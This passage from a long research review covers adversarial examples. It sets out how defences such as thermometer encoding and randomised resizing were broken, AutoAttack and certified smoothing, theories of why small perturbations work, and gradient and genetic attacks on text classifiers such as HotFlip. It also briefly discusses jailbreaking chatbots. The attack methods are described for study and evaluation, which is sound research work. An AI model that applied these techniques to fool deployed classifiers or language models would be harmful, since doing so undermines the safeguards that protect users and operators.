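3. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss, and go on to the next batch.

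Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although different weights would lead to different attacks. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks. The limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (8 of the 255 brightness steps) for CIFAR-10.

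| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's objective | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD, one start (40 steps for MNIST, 20 for CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An ordinary MNIST network of the same design got 99.2% of normal digits right but only 6.4% of digits altered by a single gradient step, so the improvement was very large. However, MNIST is easier to defend than most image sets, because a network could undo most changes of up to 0.3 by rounding each pixel to black or white. Rounding doesn't work on CIFAR-10, where the network failed on more than half of the attacked pictures. Its accuracy on normal pictures was also lower, at 87.3% compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

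Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image the same label, although they could learn the task well from normal images. Large networks could fit the more complicated boundary between labels that robustness requires. Training against one-step attacks with a large ε failed whatever the network's size, because the network learned to recognise the narrow range of images that the one-step method produces and remained defenceless against PGD.

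### Defences that hid the gradient

After 2016 a new defence had to withstand attacks with many steps, and several seemed to. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, much as distillation had done by accident. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh in part.

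Thermometer encoding is the case closest to a board game. It replaces each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones, so that on a scale of ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers hoped to break up the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. A tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the code, so the gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere.

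Athalye and colleagues got around this by using the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replacing each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to adversarial examples. They named the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack. Receiving only zeros and ones therefore does not by itself make a network safe. However, the attacker here could still adjust the brightness smoothly before it was encoded, whereas a Go position has no underlying continuous quantity to adjust.

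Other defences relied on randomness. One resized each picture to a random size and put it at a random place in a larger frame before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so attackers used Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws to find a change that works for nearly all of them. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over so many possibilities as "computationally impossible", but this one reduced accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

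| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy found by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture from altered or clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces a picture with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
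| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Only the defence in the last row held up. Thermometer encoding even made adversarial training less effective, because its designers had trained the network against their own weak attack and it did not learn to resist stronger ones.

A designer can often notice a hidden gradient without inventing a new attack. Many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step, and an attacker who sees the weights should do at least as well as one who does not. With no limit on the change, any attack should succeed every time, since it can replace the whole picture. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. If a test violates any of these expectations, the attack is failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. Thermometer encoding had failed one of these checks in its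 designers' own results. Examples transferred from another network had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Designers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences and, with existing techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one below what its designers had reported. Most of the defences left the network as easy to fool as an undefended one.

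Many designers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks that broke earlier defences but did not suit their own. Others had made their attacks too complicated. When a defence includes a detector, for instance, an attacker may be tempted to add a loss term for each component, and the terms then conflict. Tramèr and colleagues preferred the simplest loss that could work. Against several detectors, they picked a normal image from another class and altered x until the network's internal values matched that image's, so that the detector had nothing unusual to find.

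One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the input changes which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to its wider trend. In such cases the attacker can try a method that compares the network's outputs on many nearby inputs instead of using the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. The same year Croce and Hein automated what could be automated. Their AutoAttack, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings:

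- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, applied to the ordinary loss
- the same version of PGD applied to a ratio of logits, which stays the same if all the logits grow a hundredfold, as they did under distillation
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches and uses no gradient

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Designers can no longer make their defence look better by choosing too few steps or a bad step size, and Square Attack detects many defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that excludes types of defence known to obstruct gradients without improving robustness. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy found for each network by other attacks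 (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022), so a specially designed attack can still correct an AutoAttack score that is too high. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the new standards have greatly reduced the number of weak defences that attract attention, and adversarial training is one of the few defences that still show an advantage.

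### Randomised smoothing

A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. Testing with attacks cannot prove this, however strong they are, because they may miss an example that exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, gives a certification method that works with any classifier, however large, because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

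The method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

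The formula follows from how much the cloud of noisy copies around the original image overlaps with the cloud around the altered one. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, its cloud also moves by r, and when r is small compared with σ the two clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the leading label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These probabilities are equal when r = R, so the leading label stays ahead at any smaller distance.

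With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16. If the classifier is less sure, with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, R falls to 0.42. Raising σ increases R for given p_A and p_B, but the extra noise makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p_A, so the user has to trade accuracy against the size of the certificate. In practice p_A and p_B are estimates from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

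The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in the L2 norm. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 size of 1.74, which is more than either certificate above allows. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, which exploits this limit with changes that are large in the L2 norm but hard for a person to notice. The altered picture receives a wrong label and its own certificate. That certificate is mathematically correct, because it guarantees only that small further changes won't alter the label, not that the label is right.

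*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general form of smoothing that works with discrete inputs and with random changes other than Gaussian noise. On a board, one could add and remove stones at random, but many of the resulting positions would be illegal or have a different winner, so a vote among them might reveal little about the original position.

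### Robust and clean accuracy today

By 2024 researchers were improving adversarial training by scaling it up. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 real training images. The network reached 74% accuracy against AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous record.

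The current leader on RobustBench uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method by Amini and colleagues that takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations in its internal values. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 networks on the leaderboard with the best ordinary classifiers. The leaders in July 2026 were:

| Images and limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
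|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture, 100 classes), L-infinity 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

An undefended network scores close to zero in the second column, so the gain is real. On CIFAR-10 the gain since 2017 is about 30 points, and clean accuracy has also risen. But the best robust network still gets about 6% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, against 0.5% for the best ordinary one. Part of the difference comes from the networks' designs rather than from adversarial training. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same or a very similar design, the average gap was 8.5 points instead of 17.9.

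Robustness scores still depend on the choice of attack. In *MeanSparse*'s tests, the leading CIFAR-10 network scores 78.2% against 50 steps of PGD, about three points more than against AutoAttack. Researchers still use the same attacks to test new defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results for the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack, and its defence again slightly lowers accuracy on clean images. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which suggests that fewer people are competing for the record.

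Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 should level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than they used to set their own record.

They then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack would also be about 90%. In roughly one picture in ten, the permitted change had made the original label a poor description. A picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. Those pictures are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, because the right answer has changed. The human test was small, but if its estimate is about right, more than a third of the network's remaining errors come from a perturbation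 set that includes changes to the right answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had called the gap between people and machines "astonishingly large", but for the best networks the gap is now smaller than the leaderboard suggests.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that after a decade of work, even the "toy" problem of small changes to images remains "largely unsolved", and that researchers have moved on to large language models, where the problems are harder. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, which is to produce a wrong label, and a clear limit on the size of the change, such as 8/255. An attacker who wants a chatbot to produce harmful text can write anything, and there is no formal definition of "harmful". Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, but that model can be wrong or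 open to attack itself.

The attacks are also harder to find. Text is discrete, so gradients help much less than they do with pixels, and people still find better attacks by hand than programs do by optimisation. If an automatic attack fails against a language model, the search may simply have been poor. The failure is therefore weaker evidence for a defence than a failed PGD attack on an image network whose designer has checked for hidden gradients. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers often cannot repeat a test on the same system.

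Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the field has finally moved from an artificial problem to real ones, and must accept that these are harder. Another is that newer language models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this is probably true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest, which are the ones that matter if a single success can do serious harm. They recommend working on small, exactly defined problems where progress can be measured. Board games largely fit that description, because their rules define which positions are legal and who has won. But board positions are discrete, like sentences, which makes adversarial examples harder to search for, so a failed search is weak evidence that there are none.

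## Why the noise works, explanations from 2018 to 2026

Attacks and defences both improved while researchers still disagreed about why the noise works. The linearity argument of 2014 explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Researchers later proposed that the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, in the training data, or in the way networks store information. More than one of these explanations may be right.

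### The geometric account

In a space with many dimensions, a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The classifier has to identify which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on.

"Adversarial Spheres" (2018) trained a network on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart in 500 dimensions, and the network made no errors on 20 million new points. PGD still found errors when restricted to the surface of the inner sphere, where the right answer is always the same. A random point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

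Their theorem explains why. Let E be the part of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, p its accuracy there, and d(E) the average distance from a random point to E. Then for any classifier with p at least 0.5 but below 1,

d(E) ≤ O( Φ⁻¹(p) / √n )

where n is the number of dimensions, O allows for a constant factor, and Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse normal function as in randomised smoothing.

A classifier would have to gather its errors in a cap around one pole to keep them as far as possible from other points. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the sphere's surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap with 1% of them starts at 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10, and a typical point is about that far from an error.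 Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises the distance only to about 0.23.

The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly, that L2 distance is the right measure, and that the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that their errors were nearly as far from the data as the theorem allows. So on this task, a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. One design suited to spheres learned the task perfectly from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples.

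Photographs do not cover a sphere evenly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the theorem a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robust image classification is impossible. Ilyas and colleagues say geometry cannot be the full explanation, because adversarial training produces fairly robust networks on standard images. But the geometric account has some experimental support. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that attacks consistently become easier as input dimensions increase, but leaves open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.

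Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a newer version of this account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, based on how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives a class such as "cat" a probability above 0.9. They repeat this to collect a sample of images that the network confidently classifies as cats, then estimate how many directions the sample varies in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the "cat" region nearly fills the space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, the estimate tended to be lower for networks with higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust had about 250 directions.

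That result is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues demonstrate a causal link only in a simplified model where the regions are ellipsoids. The measurement also partly depends on how easily the network is fooled, which is what it is meant to explain. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, so it stops early on an easily fooled network, while the sample still varies in almost as many directions as the noise it started from.

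### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including those too faint for people to notice. An attacker can reverse such a pattern without visibly changing the picture.

The definition covers two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. E is the average over the data, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x.

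- A feature is *useful* if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- It is *robustly useful* if E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if it is useful but fails the second test for every γ, including zero.

Suppose two features have averages of 0.5 and 0.3, and an attacker can shift the first by at most 0.2 and the second by at most 1.0. The attacker can then lower the averages to 0.3 and −0.7, so the first feature still points to the right label but the second points to the wrong one.

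To test whether attacks really exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on attacked images with apparently wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give every training image the next label in the list, so that all cats become "deer".
3. Alter each image with PGD, by at most 0.5 in the L2 norm, to make the network give it the new label. The picture still looks like a cat.
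4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary images with correct labels.

The second network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. If it had learned only what people can see, it would have called real cats "deer" and got almost everything wrong. It must have learned from the noise, and the patterns in the noise must also occur in real pictures of deer. In another version of the experiment, each image got a random new label. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animals into nine classes, with an L2 limit of 3 on the noise.

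| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

They also tried removing the non-robust features. For each training image, they took another picture at random and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original image. Ordinary training on the altered pictures gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% against attacks with an L2 size of 0.25. Training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Because only the training images differed, this is evidence that non-robust features cause vulnerability in real image networks. The protection was limited, since accuracy fell to 21.9% against attacks twice as large,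 compared with 70.9% for adversarial training.

The account would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks that learn from similar data should pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. With only five designs, this evidence is suggestive but not strong.

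### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of robust features, and trained a linear classifier on only features known to be robust. After training on the randomly relabelled images, it got 23.5% of ordinary test images right, so robust features explain part of that result. After training on the version that gave each image the next label in the list, it got only 6.8%, worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they had included this version because its robust features point to the wrong label.

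Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that the second network could learn without any altered images. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and relabelled the 50,000 training images with its answers. A new network, trained only on the 18,768 images whose new labels were wrong, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test images. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network and that the second one partly copies it. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this fits their view, because they think the second network copies the first one's features. If those features were useless on real photographs, a network that copied them would do badly there.

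Nakkiran's comment *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) was the most damaging to a strong reading of the paper. Nakkiran built attacks that fool one network but not ten others, then repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks.

| Attack, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the attacked ones |
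|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A network can therefore also fail on patterns that are useless for classification. In a second demonstration, Nakkiran added slight pixel noise to all-black and all-white pictures and mislabeled one in ten. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel on this task. A network trained until it fit even the wrong labels misclassified almost every picture after changes of 0.01.

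Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in a network will not remove them all. Their paper's title suggests a stronger claim. Nakkiran's first experiment also supports them in two ways. The attacks from which the second network learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. The labels in that experiment also came from the first network, so leaked labels alone cannot explain why a second network trained on PGD images learns to classify real ones.

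However, the definition of a non-robust feature has a gap. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that adding a useless, fragile pattern to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agree but reply that their second network could not have learned to classify real images from such mixtures, because the robust part would have had the wrong label.

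### Superposition

Research on superposition tries to describe what happens inside a network during an attack, which neither account does. Networks seem to represent concepts as directions among the values in a layer. A layer with 500 values has only 500 perpendicular directions, but it can store more than 500 concepts if their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition, and they call the effect of one concept on another interference. They also call the stored concepts "features", whereas for Ilyas and colleagues a feature was any function of the input. Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

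Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer contains h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer reads the strength of feature 1 by taking the product v₁·h. Since v₁·v₂ and v₁·v₃ are both −0.5, the reading is

v₁·h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

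Suppose the network reports feature 1 whenever this reading is above 0.5. With strengths (0.6, 0, 0), the reading is 0.6, and the network correctly reports feature 1. If an attacker raises each of the other two features to 0.15, the reading falls to 0.45 and the network misses feature 1, although its strength is still 0.6. In three dimensions, the arrows could be perpendicular, and the other two features would not affect the reading.

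The arrangement of the arrows matters as well as their number. If the network instead has to name the strongest feature, the even arrangement never fails. Each reading is 1.5 times the feature's own strength, minus half the sum of all three strengths, and that half-sum is the same for every feature, so the strongest feature always has the highest reading. Errors become possible if v₃ points directly away from v₁ and v₂ is perpendicular to both. Strengths of (0.6, 0.5, 0) then give readings of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.6, and the network correctly names feature 1. Raising feature 3 to 0.2 lowers the first reading to 0.4, so the network names feature 2 even though feature 1 is still the strongest.

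### Experiments on superposition

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. A network stores more features when each is usually absent, so they controlled superposition by varying how often the features were absent. Attacks generally did more damage to networks with more superposition, apart from an unexplained dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. The experiments therefore show causation in both directions in these small networks, but the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is a little weaker because changing how often features are absent also changes the data.

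Gorton and Lewis could not adjust superposition in a full-sized image network, so there they tested only whether making a network robust reduces it. They took versions of the image network ResNet18 that had been adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes, and estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a layer's values into individual features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Adversarial training probably caused the smaller errors, but this does not show that superposition made the ordinary network vulnerable.

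Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their small network receives evidence for k classes, compresses it into m values and names the class with the most evidence. The true answer is a simple sum, so they could check that an attack had not changed it. When m equalled k, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tried. With m fixed, accuracy under attack fell as k rose. This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples.

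They also derived a formula for the best attack. To push the network from class j to class k, the attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ). In the example with v₃ opposite v₁, moving the answer from feature 1 to feature 2 means lowering feature 1 and raising features 2 and 3, all by the same amount. PGD doesn't use the formula, but its attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction, where 1 is a perfect match and a random direction scores about 0.

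Whether an attack on one network also worked on another depended on how similarly the two arranged their features. When features occurred independently in the training data, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When a single cyclic pattern linked all the features, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

For image classifiers, the evidence is mostly correlational. Stevinson and colleagues put a layer of m values just before the network's final layer and checked whether interference predicted how each attack affected the classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 for m = 2 but only 0.16 for m = 10. Attacks still succeeded with m = 10, so crowding in the last layer cannot be the only cause. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough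 to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. According to Elimadi, adversarial training reduces superposition because the network gives up its non-robust features and has fewer left to store. The experiment used the same kind of small network that Gorton and Lewis used, with 30 strong features multiplied by 6 and 70 weak ones multiplied by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none.

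Adversarial training clearly caused the networks to drop features here, but the weak features do not closely match the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which help predict a label. Elimadi's network has no labels and only reconstructs its input. The attacker's limit was also several times the largest value a weak feature could take, so it is not surprising that the network lost those features. Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features, either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested several image network designs and found that, as capacity grew, the effect of adversarial training shifted from reducing the number of features towards increasing it.

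### Predictions for a few discrete changes

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a version of the geometric account for discrete inputs. The inputs are strings of n zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the classifier gets 1% of them wrong. When n is large, flipping at most 1.17√n bits in each is enough to turn half of all strings into errors. For 361 bits, one for each point on a Go board, that is about 22 flips.

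Applying this to Go is a shaky inference because real positions look nothing like random strings. Still, changing 22 stones would transform a position, so the geometric account gives no particular reason to expect errors one or two stones away. It does not rule them out, because the theorem only limits how far away errors can be.

Ilyas and colleagues tested only images, so applying their account to board games is also an inference. Whether a feature counts as non-robust under their definition depends on which changes the attacker may make. In Go, a feature would be non-robust if it usually indicates who is winning but adding one or two stones can reverse what it indicates. If networks rely on such features, the stones that mislead them should resemble patterns that go with winning in ordinary games, and should often mislead other programs trained on similar games. One could test this by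 repeating the relabelling experiment on a board, training a new network on altered positions labelled with the first network's wrong evaluations and then measuring how well it judges ordinary positions.

None of the experiments on superposition involved changing pieces on a board, though Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that networks can store the state of a board game as directions. This suggests that an attacker limited to two stones needs stones whose features interfere strongly with the feature under attack. Most added stones should then have almost no effect, while a few have a large one, and the network's weights should help to identify those few. The harmful stones might be unrelated to winning in ordinary games, and if so, the relabelling experiment should fail on a board.

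## Adapting the attacks to text, software and other discrete inputs, from 2016

An attacker can change a text, a program or a board position only by whole items. From 2016, researchers adapted the image attacks to such inputs by using the gradient only to rank the possible changes, by searching without a gradient, or by treating each choice as a probability during the search. Fooling the network soon became fairly easy. It was harder to show that the altered text kept its meaning or that the altered program still worked, and some success rates fell sharply when other researchers checked this.

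### Why a gradient step fails on words

A network that processes text first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to these numbers, just as for pixels. But only the vectors of real words are valid inputs, and a gradient step nearly always produces a vector that matches no word.

Suppose a network stores "good" as (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" as (0.6, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss at "good" is (−2, 1). A fast gradient sign step of 0.1 moves the vector to (0.9, 0.3), which does not correspond to any word. Rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again, which undoes the attack. A step of 0.3 would end close to "fine". But in a real network the vectors have hundreds of entries, and the word nearest to the end of a long step may be largely unrelated to the original.

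Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues faced this problem in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), when they attacked a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. To replace a word, their attack compared its vector with those of the words in a 10,000-word dictionary. It chose the word whose difference from the current one best matched the gradient, comparing only the signs of their components. It replaced more words in this way until the label changed.

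Changing an average of about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews in its training set. The network was not strong, since it had classified all of those reviews correctly before the changes but only 78% of new ones. The altered reviews were also poor English. One began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", with "Excellent" replacing "I".

### Ranking swaps with the gradient

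Comparing signs ignores the size of each difference. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the whole gradient instead. Suppose an attacker replaces token a (a character or a word) with token b, and their vectors are v_a and v_b. The loss then rises by approximately

gain(a → b) = (v_b − v_a) · ∇J

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss at that position. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap in the text. Trying the swaps one by one would take 13,800 runs of the network for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

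The estimate can mislead. In the example above, suppose "decent" has the vector (0.2, 0.1) and adding (u, v) to the vector of "good" actually raises the loss by −2u + v − 2u².

| Replacement for "good" | Change in the vector | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | (−0.4, 0.3) | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| "decent" | (−0.8, −0.1) | 1.5 | 0.22 |

The gradient ranks "decent" first, although "fine" does more than three times as much damage. The gradient describes the loss only close to "good", and "decent" is farther away. Someone attacking an image would take a smaller step and recompute the gradient, but there is no smaller step between two words.

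Swaps also affect one another, so the two best single swaps may not make the best pair. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising altered texts at every stage.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a network that reads news reports character by character and sorts them into four subjects. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, and could only turn words into non-words, so that a reader would see a misspelling. The attack succeeded on 98% of the reports. In a report on the centenary of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's classification from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. People sorted the altered reports almost as well as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.7% compared with 87.5%.

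Swapping whole words succeeded much less often. The attack targeted a network that judged the sentiment of film reviews. Each replacement had to have a similar vector to the original word and be the same part of speech, and common words such as "the" could not be replaced. With one or two swaps, the attack found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews it tried. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the networks and tasks were different, but the difference in which changes were allowed probably explains much of the gap.

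The experiments also suggest that training on real altered text is a better defense than adding noise to the character vectors during training, which produces inputs that don't correspond to any text. Training the news network on HotFlip's misspellings reduced the attack's success rate to 69%, while adding noise reduced it only to 87%.

### Searching without a gradient

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, gave up the gradient altogether and used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by combining the best of them. It needs only gray-box access. For a film review it works like this:

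1. Make 60 copies of the review and alter one word in each. To do so, pick a word at random, find up to eight near-synonyms, keep the four that a language model considers most natural in that place, and insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
2. Run the network on every copy, and stop if one of them gets the wrong label.
3. Keep the best copy. Replace the others with "children" of two copies, taking each word from one parent or the other at random and preferring parents with a high probability of the wrong label. Alter one more word in each child.
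4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 20 generations.

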